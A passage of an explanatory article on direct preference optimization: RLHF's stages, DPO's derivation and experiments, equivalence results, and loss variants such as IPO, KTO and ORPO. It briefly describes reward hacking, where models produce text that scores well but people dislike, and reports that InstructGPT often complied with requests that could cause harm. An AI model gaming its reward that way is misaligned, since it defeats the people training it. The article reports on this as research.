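# Direct preference optimization and open tools: how preference training became cheap, and what spread with it

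## What did preference training require before 2023?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, adjusting the model to favour the answer marked as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train the first ChatGPT. Until then, only a few large laboratories had done this kind of training. With DPO, free software and public datasets, one person could do it. The laboratories had developed RLHF in large part to make models behave safely, and it is not clear that safe behaviour spread with the technique.

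### What the training acts on

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate an answer, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a three-token answer with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, so their probabilities are tiny (200 tokens at 0.5 each give about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹). The formulas below use logarithms for this reason.

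A model that has only been pretrained gives high probability to whatever tends to come next on the web, which is often not an answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Post-training, which is all the training after a model has learned to predict text, makes this difference by raising the probability of some answers and lowering that of others.

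### The three stages of RLHF

OpenAI's InstructGPT, from March 2022, set the standard recipe. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of the company's GPT-3 model. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model was trained on them by ordinary next-token prediction, which raised the probability of those answers token by token.

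*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which describes how Meta trained its chat model Llama 2-Chat, points out, however, that a model trained to imitate people also learns their careless answers and can hardly do better than the best writers among them. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could have written neither. Meta stopped at 27,540 written examples. By then the model's own answers were often as good as the contractors', and the annotation effort seemed better spent on comparing answers.

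Those comparisons feed the second stage. A labeller sees a prompt with two answers and picks one, which yields a preference pair: a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. From many such pairs the developers train a reward model, usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that puts out a single score for the whole answer. The pairs record choices and the reward model has to produce scores, so something must connect the two. That link is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

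$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that a labeller will pick A 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and no difference gives 50%.

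Training then adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B, and training adjusts the scores much more in the second case. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation of human preference, not a law of nature.

OpenAI's reward models predicted a labeller's choice roughly as well as another labeller would have. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted their choices about 72% of the time, or just under 70% for labellers whose data had been left out of the training data. Meta's safety reward model ordered 94% of safety pairs correctly when the labeller had called the chosen answer "significantly better", but only 55% when the labeller saw next to no difference.

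In the third stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a brake this goes wrong. A reward model is accurate only on the kind of answers it was trained on, and a strong enough push towards high scores ends in text that scores well and that people dislike, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and make the new model pay for moving away from it:

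$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

In this formula, x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The first term is the average score of the answers π now writes. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π's probabilities have drifted from π_ref's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability to π_ref's, averaged over the answers π writes, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. Beta sets how strongly the formula penalizes drift.

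Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, worth 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. Its average reward is 0.5. Moving to 90% on the better answer raises the average to 0.9, at a KL divergence of 0.37. The penalty is beta times that divergence. With beta at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.04, which leaves a net score of 0.86. With beta at 2, the penalty is 0.74, which leaves 0.16, less than the model had before the change. OpenAI used a beta of 0.02, and Meta used 0.01 for its smaller models and 0.005 for its larger ones. The effect of these small values depends on the scale of the reward scores. The penalty also keeps answers varied, since the highest-reward policy without it would give the same top-scoring answer every time.

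A written token is a discrete choice, so developers cannot use ordinary calculus to trace the score back through the text to the model's weights. They used reinforcement learning instead, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, 512 of them in both projects. The reward model scores the answers, and the program subtracts the KL penalty. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected result at each point in an answer. PPO makes tokens more likely where the result was better than that estimate and less likely where it was worse. It also limits the size of each step. Once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction, 20% in both projects, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. The updated model then writes the next batch. This stage of InstructGPT's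 training took 500 rounds, or 256,000 answers.

### Why so few could run it

Before 2023, preference training required three things that small groups lacked: enough computing hardware to hold several models and generate a lot of text, the skill to keep training stable, and many human comparisons of model responses.

PPO in this form runs four networks at once: the model being trained, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. OpenAI saved computing power by using a reward model and a value function with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) each, even when the model being trained had 175 billion. Meta ran two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

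The training also needs fresh text, which the model generates one token at a time. Meta's software split the model's weights across many machines, which worked well for the learning steps but made generation about 20 times slower. Engineers later avoided this slowdown by gathering the weights on each machine before generation began. A round of PPO on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds on average, and a run took 200 to 400 rounds, so one attempt took between 18 and 37 hours on a large cluster.

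Developers usually needed more than one attempt to make preference training work. Rafailov and colleagues call RLHF "complex and often unstable", and the developers' own accounts support this. OpenAI found that training reward models at 175 billion parameters could be unstable, which was another reason it used small ones. Its reward models also overfitted if they were trained on the same data more than once. Touvron and colleagues write that reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability and seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to language researchers. Meta trained its early versions with rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and is then trained on the one with the highest score, and introduced PPO only after the fourth version. Even so, the same team concluded that reinforcement learning was highly effective for its cost and time, so the difficulty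 was more in getting it to work than in the results.

Preference training also required people to rank answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors using a screening test and gave them detailed written instructions and a chat room where researchers answered their questions. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so the rankings contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before OpenAI discarded ties.

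Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. The best-known public set at the time, the helpful and harmless comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic, had about 166,000. Meta had to keep collecting data because the chat model's answers changed as it improved, and the reward model's accuracy could fall quickly on answers unlike those it was trained on. Labellers worked in weekly batches, comparing answers from the latest versions. The reward models were still improving with more data when collection ended.

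Computing power was a smaller obstacle, at least for a company that had already built the underlying model. Ouyang and colleagues reported that supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second) and the PPO stage took 60, while pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. PPO therefore used about twelve times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, but less than 2% as much as pretraining.

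Lambert recalls that doubts about whether RLHF was needed at all lasted longest among open groups, which could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. In 2023 people often said that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment", instruction tuning being another name for the first stage. The price of data probably made this argument more appealing. Meta's report came out in July 2023, two months after the DPO paper, and still describes the old recipe at full scale.

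### Why RLHF counts as an alignment method

RLHF came partly out of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Lambert traces its modern form to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained agents in Atari games from human choices between clips of play. He notes that researchers soon afterwards proposed reward models as a tool for studying alignment in general. Ouyang and colleagues, who were on OpenAI's alignment team, wanted models to be helpful, honest and harmless. They argued that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, so making a model larger would not by itself make it better behaved.

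Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should draw only on the source text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. But InstructGPT's scores on several public language benchmarks fell, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the PPO stage. The team called such losses an "alignment tax" and cared about them because any safety technique "with a high tax might not see adoption."

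During training, OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but no fewer when it did not. When asked to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that in most cases it did what the user asked, even where that could lead to harm. They also said the training had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, rather than to human values at large.

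Meta used the same procedure and applied it to safety as well. Its labellers wrote prompts to provoke bad answers, then compared the replies under separate safety guidelines. Meta excluded every pair in which the labeller had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one. During PPO, the safety score replaced the helpfulness score whenever the prompt had a safety tag or the answer's safety score fell below 0.15. The tags were important because that cut-off alone caught only 55% of the unsafe answers in Meta's test set.

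On a standard test of toxic text, the share of toxic outputs from the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 24.6% before fine-tuning to 0.01% after it. The drop cannot be credited to RLHF alone, because Meta also wrote safe example answers for the first stage and had more than 350 people probe the model for weaknesses. For RLHF, Meta used OpenAI's reward-model loss with one small addition, and the same PPO with the same kind of KL penalty. Nothing in these methods favours a safe answer over an unsafe one, so the preference for safety came from Meta's prompts, its guidelines and the pairs its labellers produced.

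## How does DPO train on preferences without a reward model?

DPO uses the same preference pairs as RLHF and has the same objective, which is to maximise average reward minus a KL penalty. It doesn't need a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, because Rafailov and colleagues showed how to write the reward in terms of probabilities that language models already compute. The derivation uses only logarithms and the two formulas above, the Bradley-Terry model and the KL-penalised objective.

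### From the objective to the loss

Start by finding the model that would do best on the objective if training could reach any set of probabilities at all. Researchers call a model in training the policy, and the best one the optimal policy, written π*. For a single prompt x, the KL divergence is an average log ratio, so it fits inside the same average as the reward:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

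Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation. The reward term becomes r/β, which is the logarithm of exp(r/β), so it can move into the fraction:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}\right]$$

If the values in the denominator were probabilities, this would be the KL divergence between π and them, which is smallest when the two match. They do not add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum, Z(x), fixes that, and only adds a constant that π cannot affect. The optimal policy is therefore

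$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimal policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier case of two answers worth 1 and 0, each with a reference probability of one half, the optimal policy gives the better answer a probability of 62% when beta is 2 and 99.995% when beta is 0.1.

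Rafailov and colleagues took this formula from earlier work. It is hard to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could possibly give. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ answers of exactly 200 tokens. Their contribution was to turn the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

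So the reward of an answer is beta times the log of the ratio of its probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the two-answer case with beta at 2, the log-ratio terms are 0.438 and −0.562, and the prompt term is 0.562 for both. Adding them gives the original rewards, 1 and 0.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a preference pair belong to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. Writing y_c for the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one:

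$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

What remains is to put the model in training, π_θ (θ stands for its weights), in the place of π* and make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. That is the DPO loss, averaged over the pairs in the dataset:

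$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward-model loss in RLHF, −log σ of the difference between two scores. In RLHF, a separate network supplies the scores. In DPO, an answer's score is a log-probability ratio, which two language models can compute, plus the Z(x) term, which is impractical to compute but cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Fitting the scores to the labellers' choices trains the language model itself, so DPO doesn't need a second stage that uses a reward model's scores to improve the answers.

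Z(x) cancels because the training data compares answers. If labellers instead gave each answer a mark out of ten, Z(x) would stay in the formula. It cancels in the same way for full rankings, and Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of DPO for rankings of any length.

In theory, restricting the reward to this form does not rule out any preferences. Two reward functions that differ by an amount depending only on the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal policy, so training can find either one. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every family of such functions contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref), as long as the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. They call this quantity the implicit reward, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of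 the theory, adds that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated for answers to which the reference model gives a very small probability.

### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which each update moves the weights. With r̂ for the implicit reward of the model in training, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w \, \nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}\right], \qquad w = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c)\big)$$

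The log ratio's gradient pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The weight w is the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the rejected answer beats the chosen one. It is near 1 for pairs the model ranks wrongly by a wide margin and near 0 for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin, so the latter barely change the model.

Suppose beta is 0.1 and the model being trained starts as a copy of the reference model. The reference model assigns the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −38, so the rejected answer is about seven times as probable as the chosen one. After some training, the model assigns −38 to the chosen answer and −41 to the rejected one.

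| | At the start | After some training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen answer | −40 | −38 |
| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −38 | −41 |
| Margin (difference in implicit reward) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.474 |
| Gradient weight | 0.5 | 0.378 |

The chosen answer's log-probability is 2 higher than under the reference model, and the rejected answer's is 3 lower. Multiplying the difference of 5 by β = 0.1 gives a margin of 0.5, so the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474 and the weight is σ(−0.5) = 0.378. At the start of training, every pair has a margin of 0, a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5, regardless of which answer the reference model ranks higher, because the loss depends only on changes from the reference model. Since only the difference between the two changes matters, the loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable, if the rejected answer's log-probability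 falls faster.

Beta determines how far the model has to move from the reference to reach a given margin. A margin of 0.5 takes a relative shift of 5 in log-probability when beta is 0.1, but only 1 when beta is 0.5, so the weight shrinks sooner at the higher beta. A high beta therefore keeps the model close to the reference, as it does in RLHF, although DPO never calculates a KL penalty.

Rafailov and colleagues tested training without the weighting, using a method called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones. When summarizing Reddit posts, the model wrote a word or two and then repeated "when" until it ran out of space. The researchers blame the unconstrained lowering of log-probabilities. Because a log-probability has no lower limit, the model can keep improving on the objective forever by making rejected answers less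 likely, which also damages its ordinary language. In DPO, the weight shrinks as the margin between chosen and rejected answers grows.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that the weight is the same for every token in an answer, so DPO has no direct way to single out the sentence that made the answer worse. As a partial exception, when two answers open with the same words, the upward and downward pushes on those words cancel, and training acts only from the point where the answers first differ.

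The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
reference = frozen copy of the starting model
model     = trainable copy of the starting model

for each batch of (prompt, chosen, rejected):
    gain_chosen   = logprob(model, chosen)   - logprob(reference, chosen)
    gain_rejected = logprob(model, rejected) - logprob(reference, rejected)
    margin = beta * (gain_chosen - gain_rejected)
    loss   = average of -log(sigmoid(margin))
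    update the model's weights to reduce the loss
```

Here `logprob` adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, given the prompt. The answers already exist, so the model can process all the tokens of an answer at once, and training skips PPO's slow generation step. DPO also needs two networks instead of PPO's four. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert suggests computing the reference model's log-probabilities once and storing them, since that model never changes. This cuts peak memory use by about half.

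Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate that rose gradually to one millionth over the first 150 steps. They raised beta to 0.5 for one task and otherwise hardly tuned anything.

Rafailov and colleagues recommend starting from the model that wrote the answers in the dataset and using it as the reference model. People who reuse a public dataset often do not have that model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune their own model on the chosen answers alone, which brings the reference model closer to the text it will score.

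### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO and several simpler methods on three tasks. The first task was to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how well each method optimised it, which is impossible with human preferences. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on film reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and used the classifier to label all six pairs from each set of four, for a total of 150,000 pairs.

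Any method can raise the reward by moving far from the reference model, so the researchers measured reward and KL divergence together. Across 22 training runs with different settings, they tested each model every 100 steps. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier's scores. That version did not use a learned reward model, so its lower reward must come from the optimisation itself or from how well the researchers tuned it. The task is also very simple, with a small model and a reward that measures only tone.

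The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries, and used human comparisons that OpenAI had collected for an earlier project. GPT-4 then judged the new summaries against human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens; at 0 it always picks the most probable one). These figures do not show how often DPO would beat PPO, because the two were not compared directly.

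Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The comparison rests on 272 responses, so sampling error alone is about six percentage points either way, and the result is a modest win for DPO. On the same comparison, the results from GPT-4, the automatic judge, depended on the prompt. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% of the time when the prompt also asked for concision. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because it agreed better with people overall, and because GPT-4 with the first prompt chose long, repetitive summaries more often than people did. On individual DPO summaries, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 67% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another (65%).

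DPO's lead over PPO was clearer in two other respects. At high temperatures, the quality of PPO's summaries could drop to that of the base GPT-J model, while the quality of DPO's fell much less. On news articles, which neither model had seen in this training, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

The third task used Anthropic's dialogue data. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on the chosen answers and then trained it with DPO. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the chosen answers in the test set. Of the methods that needed little compute, only DPO improved on those answers. It did about as well as, or better than, sampling 128 answers to each question and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, a method that takes far too much compute for everyday use.

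The paper's dialogue experiments include no proper comparison with PPO. The researchers tried a public model that others had trained with PPO on the same data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B. They used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. The results are good evidence that DPO improves a model, but weak evidence about how it compares with well-run RLHF.

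The dialogue test also measured only helpfulness, although Anthropic's comparisons cover harmlessness too. GPT-4, the judge, was asked only which response was more helpful. The paper does not show whether the trained model had become safer. GPT-4 also sometimes missed errors. In one published example, it preferred a DPO answer for its detail, although the answer described African Americans as the dominant racial and ethnic group in the United States at the time of the civil rights movement.

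None of the models had more than 6 billion parameters, at a time when Meta was training Llama 2-Chat at 70 billion. Rafailov and colleagues left larger models to future work. They also left open whether DPO has its own form of reward hacking, which they suspected might explain a slight decline late in one dialogue run. The experiments gave good reason to try DPO, since it needed so little compute, but they did not settle whether it matches PPO at scale. Lambert now thinks the best results DPO can reach are slightly below those of reinforcement learning.

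### When DPO and RLHF reach the same model

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as optimising the same objective as RLHF. The algebra is correct but assumes ideal conditions, which later work has spelled out.

The derivation requires that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reference model give every answer some probability. The pairs also have to cover the answers that matter. PPO measures reward and drift on text the model has just written, but DPO uses only the answers in its dataset, so its loss doesn't directly measure what happens to other answers. According to Lambert, the dataset and the choice of beta fix the DPO model's final distance from the reference model, while reinforcement learning keeps responding to new samples.

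The derivation also requires that the model can represent the optimal policy. It allows π to be any set of probabilities, but a real network has a limited number of weights, and changing the probability of one answer changes others too. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves that DPO and two-stage RLHF reach the same policy if the reward model and the language model can express the same set of preferences and both can represent the best solution.

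Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what can happen otherwise. Their toy model has one adjustable weight and three possible answers, worth 2, 3 and 1, which start out equally likely. Raising the weight makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely, and lowering it does the opposite.

Now suppose that nearly all the comparisons in the dataset are between the first answer and the third. Labellers mostly prefer the first, so DPO increases the weight. That lowers the probability of the second answer, the best of the three, and the model's average reward falls below where it started. More or cleaner data of the same kind does not help. In the same setting, two-stage RLHF cannot reduce the average reward. This toy case shows that the mix of comparisons can affect DPO's results in a way that is not apparent from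 the original derivation. It does not establish how often this happens in practice, because language models have billions of weights, though still far fewer than there are possible prompts and answers.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, published in May 2026, identify a further condition, which concerns the reference model. It follows from the formula for the optimal policy:

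$$\log \frac{\pi^{*}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y_r \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)}{\beta}$$

The left side is the log ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's under the optimal policy, which is positive if the chosen answer is more probable. It equals the same log ratio under the reference model plus the reward gap divided by beta. If the reference model gives the rejected answer a high enough probability relative to the chosen one, the sum stays negative, and even a perfectly executed RLHF run produces a model that assigns more probability to the answer people liked less.

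In the worked example, the reference model's lean is −2 and beta is 0.1. If the true reward gap were 0.5, the optimal lean would be −2 + 0.5/0.1 = 3, which is the trained model's lean in the table. If the gap were only 0.1, the optimal lean would be −1, so the best model under RLHF's objective would still give the rejected answer 2.7 times the probability of the chosen one.

Yang and colleagues state that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if the optimal lean is positive for every pair in the dataset. They argue that when it is not, RLHF balances reward against closeness to the reference model, while DPO keeps increasing the model's advantage over the reference. They checked a common set-up, Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a beta of 0.1 and a public preference dataset, and found that 45.5% of the pairs did not meet the condition. The reward gap divided by beta averaged only 0.20,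 while the reference model's leans had a standard deviation of about 47. Length probably accounts for much of that spread, since every extra token lowers an answer's log-probability.

The "only if" half of this claim is weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that the substitution in DPO's derivation is valid whether or not the condition holds. Their proof that the DPO and RLHF objectives differ when the condition fails assumes that all labellers agree on each pair. On such data, a larger margin always lowers the DPO loss, so DPO moves past RLHF's solution even for pairs that meet the condition.

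The result changes if many people label the same pair and disagree as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. With a reward gap of 0.1, about 52.5% of them pick the chosen answer. The opposing pushes then balance at a margin of 0.1, and the model ends with a lean of −1, the same as under RLHF, even though the pair breaks the condition. But preference datasets usually record one choice per pair, so the one-sided case is close to what happens in practice.

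A falling DPO loss does not show that the model has come to prefer the chosen answers, and this practical warning from the paper does not depend on that proof. If the model in the worked example had moved only to −39.5 and −38.5, its loss would have fallen from 0.693 to 0.644 while it still preferred the rejected answer. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes SLiC-HF, a method from the same period that compares the model's own log-probabilities for the two answers and requires a fixed gap between them. DPO instead requires a gain over the reference model, and even a large gain may not be enough where the reference model starts far behind. Take a pair with a lean of −47, one standard deviation in the Llama measurements. By the time the model finds both answers equally probable, the gradient weight has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.009, so the pair has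 little further effect on training.

Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters by deliberately damaging the reference model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then ran DPO on the remaining pairs. The share of pairs that broke the condition rose to between 53% and 60%. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a baseline model, DPO's length-corrected win rate was 15% to 17%. Their modified loss, which demands an extra margin, scored 24% to 28% from the same damaged models. With the undamaged model, the two methods had been close, at 25% and 27%, though with a different judge. Some of DPO's low score must come from starting with a model trained on bad answers, but the modified loss started from the same models and did better. The starting model therefore matters more for plain DPO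 than the original derivation suggests, which is a second reason to fine-tune on good answers first.

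## Does anything work better than plain DPO?

Changing DPO's training data has so far made more difference than changing its loss. The loss takes a few lines of code and is easy to change, and by the end of 2024 researchers had published at least 19 alternatives. Most of them change one part of the loss but still raise the probability of chosen answers and lower that of rejected ones without a reward model. Other researchers kept the loss and worked on the data, because DPO learns from a fixed dataset, while PPO learns from text the model has just written.

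### Four changes to the loss

Identity preference optimization (IPO) was designed to reduce overfitting in DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that DPO's constraint to stay close to the reference model weakens as labels become more one-sided. If every labeller prefers answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry model can fit the labels only with an infinite reward gap, so the best policy gives B a probability of zero, whatever the value of beta.

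Unanimous labels are common even where people disagree. If 80% of people would pick A, three labellers will all pick it about half the time, and a pair with a single label is always unanimous. Unanimous labels cause less trouble for RLHF in practice, because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks this protection.

IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

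$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

The first two terms are the model's gain on the chosen answer minus its gain on the rejected one, and 1/(2β) is a target for that difference. With beta at 0.1 the target is 5, which is where the previous section's worked example ended. At that point the IPO loss is zero and the pair stops affecting the model, while DPO's gradient weight is still 0.378. If the difference goes past the target, IPO reduces it. If labellers split 80 to 20 on a pair, IPO settles at a difference of 3 and DPO at about 14. If they all agree, IPO settles at 5, while DPO keeps increasing the difference without limit.

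The 2024 survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. IPO uses the same pairs and two models as DPO, so it doesn't reduce the computing required. At most, it removes the need to work out when to stop a DPO run.

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) cuts the cost of labels. Verdicts on single answers, such as a user's thumbs up or thumbs down, are cheaper and faster to collect than preference pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such verdicts. They based it on prospect theory, in which Kahneman and Tversky described how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point:

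$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\right], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

Here r is the log ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The reference point z₀ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the two models. λ_D and λ_U are the weights for good and bad answers, and λ_y is whichever applies. The loss on a good answer falls only if r rises more than z₀, so broad changes to the model that raise both equally don't help.

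The curve σ is flat at both ends, so KTO barely updates the model on examples it has already learned or on those it gets badly wrong. DPO gives the badly wrong ones the most weight. Giving them little weight helps when the label is a mistake, but the model may never learn correct examples that are difficult.

Ethayarajh and colleagues split ordinary preference pairs into single good and bad examples and used them to train models of 1 to 30 billion parameters with KTO. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO did about as well as DPO at every size, although its labels carried less information. They then discarded 90% of the good examples, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still beat its DPO counterpart. For Mistral 7B, they kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The KTO model's answers beat the dataset's own in 63% of comparisons, and the DPO model's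 answers did so in 60%, a difference within the margin of error. KTO doesn't save computing time, because estimating z₀ takes an extra pass through the model.

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) removes both the reference model and the separate fine-tuning stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, started from a flaw in supervised fine-tuning. They trained a small model on the chosen answers in Anthropic's dialogue data and watched the rejected answers become more probable at nearly the same rate, since both are plausible dialogue and nothing in the loss penalises the worse one. ORPO adds that penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

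$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_c) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_c)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_r)}\right)\right], \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1 - p(y)}$$

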